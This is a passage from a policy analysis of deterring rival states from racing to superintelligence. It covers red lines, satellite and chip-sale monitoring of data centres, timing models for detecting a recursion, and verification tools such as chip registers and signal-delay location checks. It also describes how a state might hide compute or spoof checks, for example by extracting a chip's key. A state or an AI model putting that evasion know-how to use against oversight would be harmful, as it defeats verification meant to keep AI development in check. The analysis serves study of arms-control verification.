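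The comparison with tax law is stronger. When a rule is precise, people can see exactly how to keep to its letter while defeating its purpose, and limits on compute or pretraining loss could be evaded in the same way. A precise line can also go out of date. A government that had promised to act only above 10^26 operations would have had to ignore some of the most capable models of 2026. A vaguer line helps to avoid this, provided both sides already have a fairly similar idea of what they are trying to prevent.

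Talks could supply that shared idea, but the proposed route to them is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis points out that the threat needs a line the deterring state can monitor, which it can do only once it has the inspections. He thinks states could avoid this problem by threatening targets unconnected with dangerous AI, but that other states would resist such threats as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja instead propose that states begin with spying and a rough line, and improve both over time. That seems more workable if AI progress is slow, since each round of clarification takes months and the models keep improving in the meantime.

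### The proposed US ban

American legislators have tried to draw a red line in domestic law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not passed. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. The magazine Reason reported his plan that month and objected that the September bill would criminalise AI already in use.

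The objection shows how hard it is to draw the line early enough without including ordinary products. The narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, could also cover too much or too little. If Congress defined the term as any use of AI to build better AI, the leading companies would already be breaking the law. A definition that required full autonomy would let a company keep a few people in the process and still get most of the acceleration.

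A ban would bind only developers under American jurisdiction, so it could not deter China directly. It could still help with deterrence, because a government that forbids an activity at home shows its rivals fairly clearly what it objects to and gives them some reason to believe that it will hold back itself. American courts could also settle borderline cases, as they do with "reasonable" care. But China would have no part in those rulings, and it might not feel safer if a judge found that a laboratory's research was only 95% automated.

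## Could a state see a rival crossing the line in time?

Wherever governments draw the line, the deterring state has to see a crossing in time to respond. Without agreed inspections, it can photograph sites from space, measure their heat, follow chip sales, read what developers publish, intercept communications and recruit people inside a project. The table below gives a rough guide to what each source offers.

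| Source | Size of a project | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A lot, for large sites | Little | When a building is ready |
| Heat and power use | Whether a site is running, and roughly how hard | Little | Little |
| Chip sales and shipments | Totals for companies and countries | A hint, from the type of chip | Little |
| Published work | Some | Some | A lot, if the developer chooses to publish |
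| Intercepted communications and human sources | Some | Potentially a lot | Potentially a lot |

### Finding large data centres

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts get leads from news reports, company announcements and social media, then look for three features in satellite images: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the analysts can use this figure to estimate the site's power and then the number of chips.

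Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very large site from a medium-sized one, but the method can produce large errors. When the analysts misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

The database's coverage has improved quickly. It opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 sites and the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the analysts concentrate on large, recent sites, and data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could together hold a great many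 chips. A government with its own satellites and spies should do better, though outsiders can only guess how much better.

The public record is much thinner for China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 then in the database, and attributed the low number to the limits of open sources. But outsiders can follow a Chinese site closely once they have found it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces a campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. The analysts judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because moving fans left coloured smears in the images. Later they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026 they put the campus at 170 MW, with computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the power of the largest known site, SpaceXAI's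 Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Images can also expose false or outdated claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and finds inconsistencies. A government would have trouble using buildings to appear further ahead or further behind than it was.

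### Hiding a data centre, or splitting it up

Small sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size usually needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW estimate comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample.

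It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Electricity records might reveal such a site, because a data centre draws a high, steady load. But a foreign government would have to obtain the records from the utilities or steal them, and cryptocurrency mines use power in much the same way.

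Tracking chip sales limits how many AI chips a rival could hide. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is still a lot, since the Colossus 2 data center has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in.

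Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide a frontier training run on the seabed, using 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable. Repairs would be much harder, because large clusters fail often and technicians cannot easily replace a cable inside a sealed capsule 35 metres down. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

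Once such a cluster was running, heat sensors would probably miss it except in calm, shallow water, and listening devices would do only slightly better. Construction would be easier to spot, because it requires large steel pressure vessels and specialised cable-laying ships, of which there are only about 60 in the world. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that governments already use geophysical sensors to look for underground construction. Suppliers of other data-centre equipment may also have records that point to a site, but Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect a well-hidden site with strong security to be hard to detect by any of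 these methods.

A state could also split a project, for example by spreading 100,000 H100-equivalents over 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 5 MW, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. Training one model across all the sites would be slow and awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect better methods for training over slow connections. The split would probably be less of a problem for thousands of AI researchers working on separate experiments.

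A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would have less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. How reassuring that is depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a sixth each year, the hidden cluster would take about 16 months to match what Colossus 2 can do today. By then the largest visible sites would have moved far ahead, so as long as the lead depends on compute, a state that keeps its cluster hidden gives up its place at the frontier.

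### What a project is for, and how far it has got

Outsiders can measure a data centre's size without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 221 MW, but names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as its possible user. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images may show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, which suggests that its computers are busy but doesn't reveal what they are running.

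People inside or close to a project can fill this gap. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plans said DeepSeek would use the chips to run finished models for customers (inference) and had no current plans to train models on them.

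That might reassure a government worried about a giant training run, but it should be less reassuring if the red line is an intelligence recursion, because using AI systems for research also means running finished models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A company could move chips from customers to research without changing anything a satellite can see.

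A state crossing the proposed red line also would not need to build more data centers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that after full automation, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster without new hardware. The main weakness of satellite monitoring for MAIM is that it works best on construction, which comes well before the red line, and may reveal nothing when a state crosses it.

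Developers' own publications are more informative. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of its research and development completed by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 days of AI agents' working time for every human working day. Foreign governments can read these figures, but companies publish them voluntarily and measure different things. A government preparing to race for superintelligence in secret would presumably tell its companies to stop publishing them.

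Intercepted messages and human sources could reveal both a project's purpose and its progress. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these methods work, because intelligence agencies keep their successes secret. An intercepted message or an informant's report may also be wrong.

### Four obstacles to observation

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold identified four problems with MAIM's reliance on observation: poor proxies for progress, sudden advances, dispersed development, and spying that provokes a rival.

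Arnold worries that states will watch proxies such as data centres, chips and compute while the decisive advance comes from a new algorithm, a new model architecture or better use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, which DeepSeek built with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their leading models. He quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The publication took their surprise as a sign that American intelligence had not looked closely enough to warn them.

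The case supports Arnold on proxies, since anyone who ranked developers by their hardware would have placed DeepSeek too low. It is weaker evidence that a state would miss a recursion. R1 was a cheap route to abilities that American companies already had, so agencies had less reason to treat it as an emergency. Officials' surprise also doesn't show that nobody in their government knew. But everyone discovered the mistake because DeepSeek released the model. A secret project would not do that, so its rivals could go on underestimating it.

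OpenAI surprised observers in a different way on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model that outsiders had not seen. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The company had given a hint in September, when it announced an AI-generated result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But a government that judged OpenAI by its products would have underestimated it until the company chose to publish. Even then, the manuscripts showed the model's ability in mathematics but did not establish how well it could run AI research.

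Arnold also worries that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to track. The surprises from DeepSeek and OpenAI don't settle whether it does, because public information doesn't show how long either company had the relevant abilities before outsiders knew. A gap of months would mean that outsiders were slow to notice, but they had little chance of noticing sooner if it was only weeks.

Monitoring is harder when development is spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, with more in Europe, and many have several sites. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily than the United States can, because American companies have lax security and work in an open society, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that watches for spies. This imbalance complicates mutual deterrence, which requires each side to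 see what the other is doing. But the task is smaller than the number of laboratories suggests, because few have enough chips to support a recursion on a large scale, and a state could focus on those.

The last of the four problems is that spying can itself start a crisis. A state cannot easily tell whether an intruder wants to check on its progress or steal its methods, and Arnold points out that the same operation can do both. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in effect that this is nothing new, since intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI. That is probably true, but under MAIM a government would have to do more than tolerate some espionage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that a regime based on sabotage needs projects secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to look inside. It is hard to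 see how a company could meet both requirements.

### How many alarms would be true?

A state can miss a rival crossing the line, or believe a rival has crossed it when it hasn't. Arnold imagines American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and begin sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

False alarms can outnumber true ones even when monitoring is fairly accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of rival projects are crossing the line, and that monitoring flags 90% of those projects and 10% of innocent ones. Among 1,000 projects, monitoring would flag 45 of the 50 that were crossing the line and 95 of the 950 that were innocent. About 32% of the 140 alarms would be true, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three. If better analysis cut the false flags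 to 1% of innocent projects, about 83% of alarms would be true.

The 5% is better read as how likely analysts considered a crossing before the alarm, since no state has 1,000 rivals. The same alarm would be stronger evidence late in a race, when analysts would already consider a crossing more likely. If they already put the chance at 50%, an alarm from the original, less accurate monitoring would be right 90% of the time.

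A cautious government could wait for a second source to confirm an alarm. If that source were equally accurate and independent of the first, 81% of the alarms raised by both would be true. But the government would catch only 81% of crossings instead of 90%, and it would lose time waiting. Independent sources would also be hard to find. Arnold expects rivals to spread disinformation about their progress, and one good deception might fool both sources.

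Fear of error can push governments the other way. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks that side's project is close to success, and so decides to attack first. A false alarm on one side then gives the other good reason to fear an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they deny that this is a fault of MAIM. They say any race to superintelligence would leave states uncertain about each other, and frightened states might attack too early with or without a deterrence regime. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They argue that the measures they recommend alongside the threat would make such mistakes rarer and less dangerous.

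This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the second condition for deterrence is met, because a state still can't respond to a crossing it can't see. The reply also assumes that governments would turn to sabotage even without a policy of doing so. If many would otherwise have responded to a doubtful alarm by speeding up their own research, a policy of sabotage would turn some false alarms into attacks. The escalation ladder reduces that risk, since a government can respond to weak evidence with more espionage and save harsher measures for strong evidence, but escalating in steps takes time.

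### Would there be enough time?

A response arrives in time only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < warning time.

Suppose a government needs three months to detect a crossing, one to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage. It would finish seven months early if sabotage could still work up to a year after the crossing, but with only one month it would be too late even if it detected the crossing at once, because deciding and acting take two months. Barnett and Scher describe the same requirement using "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level, within which its rivals have to detect the attempt and respond.

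A state could easily detect a rival's construction in time. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the clearing of the land and the opening of the first building. A recursion on existing chips would give no such warning, so whether a state could detect it in time would depend on how long the recursion took.

The shortest estimates rest on argument more than data. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a fast takeoff as one that takes "minutes, hours, or days". Bostrom is defining a scenario there, without estimating its likelihood. Hendrycks and Khoja describe Abecassis as worried about a fast recursion that would take days to weeks. Their own estimate is months to years, but they do not set out the projections behind it. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article also expected a recursion to take months and to be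 detectable, but gave no calculation.

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and a co-author estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. The estimates come from a simple model whose inputs are largely judgements. A reader on the LessWrong forum objected that the formal presentation could make crude guesses look like evidence.

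Chan and colleagues start from historical data, using a quantity called the returns to research effort, r, which compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Earlier research on three areas of AI gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

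Several bottlenecks could slow or prevent an explosion in AI capabilities. Large training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Experiments may also need ever more compute as models grow, in which case the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. These bottlenecks would lengthen the warning time. But the estimate counts from full automation, and a state could gain much of its advantage earlier, while people still did a small part of the work.

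Detection would use up part of whatever time there was. Li and colleagues built a mathematical model in which improvements arrive at random, and each one makes the next arrive sooner on average. They asked how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell this acceleration from steady progress. When each improvement is small, the answer is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3),

where z depends on how much error the observer will accept, and ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, a missed acceleration or a false alarm, z is 1.645.

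With Li and colleagues' illustrative values, the model runs for about 17 months on average before progress becomes infinite, at which point the model breaks down. If each improvement raises software quality by 10%, ℓ is about 0.037 and the observer needs 29 improvements, which take about 11 months. If each raises it by 1%, the observer needs about 129, which take between six and seven months. The deterrer would then have roughly six to ten months left to decide and act, or less if the rival became too powerful to stop before the 17 months were up.

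Unlike any intelligence agency, this observer sees every improvement as soon as it happens and knows in advance how fast steady progress would be. A real agency would see some publications, a few intercepted messages and the roofs of some data centres. Li and colleagues also show that even with perfect observation, the error in predicting the deadline does not shrink relative to the time remaining. If each improvement doubled the quality of the software, the typical error would be about 37% of the average time remaining, whether that average was a year or a week. They stress that none of these figures is a forecast.

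If a recursion is too quick, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use better transparency to enforce an earlier red line with a wider margin. Barnett and Scher propose lengthening the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip plants. They warn that this might not be enough once AI can automate AI research, because a state could then break out quickly even with limited compute. States might also have to delete their most capable models, and a government would struggle to prove that it had kept no copy.

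## Could inspections and verification technology show what spying cannot?

A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres can show them what satellites and spies rarely reveal, such as how many chips a building holds and how they have been used. Such inspections are a form of verification, meaning checks that a state agrees to and that show whether it keeps a commitment. Verification could reduce both the deterrer's false alarms and the risk that a state with nothing to hide is sabotaged by mistake. But each state needs a reason to admit inspectors.

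### Using threats to win inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis objects that this is circular if the state making the threat needs inspections to know when to carry it out.

A threat against unrelated targets would avoid this circularity because it would punish the refusal itself, which anyone can see. But Abecassis warns that transparency obtained through coercion would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

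Whether the gradual route that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer can break the circle depends largely on how much the first inspections harm the inspected state. Suppose a state with no forbidden project thinks that refusing all inspections carries a 30% chance of mistaken sabotage, which would do it 100 units of harm. The expected harm from refusing is then 30 units. The state would accept a count of its chips if the secrets this exposed did it 20 units of harm, but would refuse if inspectors also wanted to read its research records, which would do it 50.

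The first visit makes refusing riskier, however. A state that has opened its buildings and then refuses to open its records looks suspicious, and its rival now knows exactly where its chips are. If the chance of sabotage after a refusal rises to 60%, refusing is worse for the state than showing the records, so it gives way again. But if allowing the chip count had meant a loss of 40 at the start, the process would never have begun.

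Pressure can therefore break the circle if an early check puts little burden on the inspected state and gives its rival useful information. The example assumes that admitting inspectors removes the danger, which is doubtful because the rival could use a list of inspection sites to choose targets. The inspected state therefore needs assurance as well as pressure. Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression or shared benefits could help turn a sabotage regime into a verified agreement.

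### Counting and locating chips

Engineers have worked out some of the proposed tools in detail, while others are little more than ideas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" tools need engineering but no fundamental research, and tools that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes. In these ratings, the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table combines the ratings with estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart.

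| Tool | What it could prove | Readiness | Estimated time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds each registered chip | Near-term | No firm estimate |
| Location check by signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance | Near-term in software; tougher hardware versions require R&D | No firm estimate |
| Cameras and seals | That declared chips have stayed in place | Usable now | None |
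| On-site inspection | What a building holds on the day | Usable now | None |
| Records of computation | How much a cluster has computed, and perhaps what | Requires R&D | Under two years for one add-on device; 18 months to four years for new chips, plus four years to spread |
| AI inspectors | Whether secret code or records break a rule | Idea | Unknown |

A chip register would work much like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium. The manufacturer would give each advanced chip a unique identifier, and the owner would report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors would then check the register against the chips in the racks. Koopmanschap and Barten found such a register in seven of the eight proposed schemes they examined. They consider tracking new chips feasible because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the most advanced lithography machines,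 and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Existing chips are the weak point of a register, since it lists only what owners declare. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as a dangerous project needs less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail well before the monitoring of declared ones. If every new chip had to be registered and none could be missed, though, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A hidden cluster would also shrink as its chips failed, because its owner could not replace them. This would require China to open its own chip plants to inspection, since controls on foreign suppliers would not cover chips made there.

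A register records where a chip should be. To check where it is, a server sends the chip a random challenge that only the chip's secret key can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A reply that arrives after t milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is no further away than

d = 150t km.

If a chip replies to a server within 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of that server. The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and notes that Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could run the check.

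According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness is that an owner who extracts the chip's secret key can have a small device near the server give the right answers while the chip works somewhere else. But the method reveals only a chip's rough location and doesn't require letting foreigners into the building, which should make it one of the easier checks to accept.

### Cameras and visits

Physical inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras that show whether anyone removes chips between visits.

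Ansari argues that such equipment should be tamper-evident, like nuclear inspectors' equipment, but need not be tamper-proof. A state that controls a building can eventually defeat almost any lock, but a broken seal or a gap in a recording shows that something has happened. This standard is realistic, but inspectors must find the evidence in time. If they return every three months and a recursion takes two, they will find the broken seal too late. Cameras that transmit continuously would shorten the delay, but they would also give foreigners a permanent view into the building.

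Cameras and chip counts show where the hardware is but not what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that if inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator should switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Governments could verify a complete halt this way with today's tools, but it is much harder to verify that a busy data centre is doing only permitted work.

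Visits also take a lot of labour and give inspectors only occasional views. Ansari describes a proposed top grade of AI audit that would add short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. Its proposers said it was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Records of what a cluster has computed

To show what its chips have been doing, a data centre could keep records that inspectors check without reading everything. For a training run, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

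1. The operator logs each job, including the chips and hours it used.
2. During training, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model and gives inspectors its hash, a short code that does not reveal the snapshot but would no longer match if anyone altered it.
3. Inspectors choose some stretches of training at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the work from one snapshot to the next and compares the results.
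5. Inspectors add up the confirmed hours and see how many remain unexplained.

Random checks can be powerful. If 1% of the stretches are false and would fail a check, the chance that 300 checks catch at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The unexplained hours are more worrying, because a small gap in the accounts of a very large cluster can hide a serious project. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 98% of them, the remaining 1.44 million equal the work of 2,000 chips running all month. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, those hours would allow about 2 × 10^24 operations a month. In five months, the total would reach 10^25, the threshold for frontier models that Anthropic wants in American law.

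*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several unsolved problems with this method. An operator might design code or data that passes a partial re-run but conceals other work, and nobody has a reliable way to detect this. The two governments would also need a small computing cluster that each trusted not to leak its secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Researchers are trying to reduce the need for trusted hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster as raw evidence of how its owner used it. Inspectors would still need other methods to establish from this evidence that the declared work was genuine and followed the rules.

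Chips could also keep their own records. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a sealed case beside the AI chip. This processor monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip, and erases its secrets if anyone opens the case. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years.

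Building meters into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites estimates that if a programme began at the end of 2026, the meters would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Mowshowitz, writing about METR's assessment of Anthropic, thought recursive self-improvement possible in 2027. If that is roughly right, it could start years before the best meters are widespread, and governments would have to rely on visits, cameras and add-on devices until then.

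Some tools also fit certain red lines better than others. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but a slow link to the outside, fast enough for a finished model to send and receive text but too slow for the group to join a large training run. This would help enforce a red line against large training runs but would do much less to enforce one against automated research, because automated researchers are finished models that exchange text, and each group could still run small experiments.

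### Checking the research itself

If the red line is fully automated AI research, inspectors need to know whether people or AI systems are doing the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher expects that others may prove undesirable after further study. Reviewing code is the most direct of these methods, but it exposes the information a developer most wants to protect.

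An AI inspector might avoid that exposure. The two governments would agree on a model and a question, such as whether a laboratory's AI systems were choosing their own experiments. They would load the model onto a sealed computer, and the laboratory would add its code and records. The model would print "yes" or "no", and the operators would then wipe the computer. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so 100 answers could reveal at most 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters.

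Nobody has built an AI inspector that rival states would trust with this job, and Scher and Thiergart say that building one depends on favourable developments in AI. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not trained the model to favour its own side, and that the laboratory had not written its records to mislead the model. They would also need proof that the records came from the real project, which requires reliable records of computation. The model would have to run on a sealed computer, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that the protected areas in current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

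A verdict without evidence would also be hard to act on. If the model flagged a violation, the accused state could call it a mistake, and its rival would have no evidence to show anyone else. Releasing the evidence would settle the dispute but expose the secrets the method was meant to protect.

Checks that rely on people may be more useful than technology in the short term. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people and need relatively little preparation. They are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were fully independent, all six together would miss fewer than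 2%, while the three that rely on people would miss 12.5% on their own.

The verification layers that rely on people could fail together, because a small, loyal team could keep quiet in interviews and produce no whistleblower. Such a team is easier to assemble when AI systems do most of the research, since fewer people need to know what the laboratory is doing. These checks are therefore likely to weaken as a project approaches the proposed red line.

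### Why inspection exposes secrets

Even good verification tools work only if governments allow them in. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because of two features. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so a government can disguise one as the other. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspection thorough enough to uncover the disguise would also reveal a great deal of other information.

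Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it has a narrow range of uses and dedicated facilities, and an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect that inspecting a leading AI model would require access to its algorithms, its training data and the ways its owner uses it. A rival could use that knowledge to gain a commercial advantage or find military weaknesses. Two governments might therefore reject the inspections that mutual restraint required, even if both preferred restraint.

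Vaynman and Volpe think these boundaries can change. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe hope deliberate choices could make military AI just as recognisable, with a cartel of leading states and companies setting the standards.

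The argument applies more to some of the red lines proposed for MAIM than to others. A red line on total compute or automated research would cover civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. To check total compute, they could count chips without seeing any algorithms. But to check for automated research, they would have to look at the work itself, so the objection about secrets still holds there. Designers of confidential checks are trying to find out whether inspectors can verify compliance without exposing secrets. The best of those checks don't exist yet, so the trade-off that Vaynman and Volpe describe remains for now.

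Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with the advocates of chip registers about how far anyone can control AI through its supply chain. They think AI is too widespread for one dominant state to control and lacks the choke points found in some other technologies. They cite DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten see choke points in the handful of companies that make advanced chips. Both views can be right, because a supplier may be able to track nearly every new chip while developers get more from the chips they already have. In that case, even an accurate register would be less and less useful for judging what the chips' owners could build.

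### Nuclear inspectors and AI regulators

The usual model for an AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to Ansari, it combines accounts of declared material with site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The samples are especially valuable because tiny particles can reveal undeclared past work with uranium, but computation leaves no such residue. The IAEA can also report a breach to the UN Security Council.

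No organisation has comparable powers over AI. Ansari notes that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on developers to report their own compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check it.

The IAEA would be only a partial precedent. Mutual deterrence of AI projects needs inspections of the strongest states, but the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their own facilities to open. The START treaties are a closer match, since they let American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visit each other's missile bases. But those inspectors counted large weapons with no civilian use.

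The European Commission has the strongest powers over AI today. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Foreign companies that want European customers have to take these powers seriously.

A government building superintelligence in secret would have no product to withdraw from the European market, and the European Commission cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia without permission. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption also covers companies' internal testing of models. A recursion would probably begin inside a laboratory,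 before any product existed, where the Commission's powers are least certain.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent expert checks on how developers manage those risks, and use of AI for the public good. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers.

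The G20 includes both the United States and China, and the independent checks could develop into a form of verification. But the compact is still only a proposal, and its guardrails cover how developers behave and don't mention chip counts or inspectors from rival states. Burnham is nevertheless giving it priority. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law.

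The United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most, have only begun to talk. In talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

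President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington for two days without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). According to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), the two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

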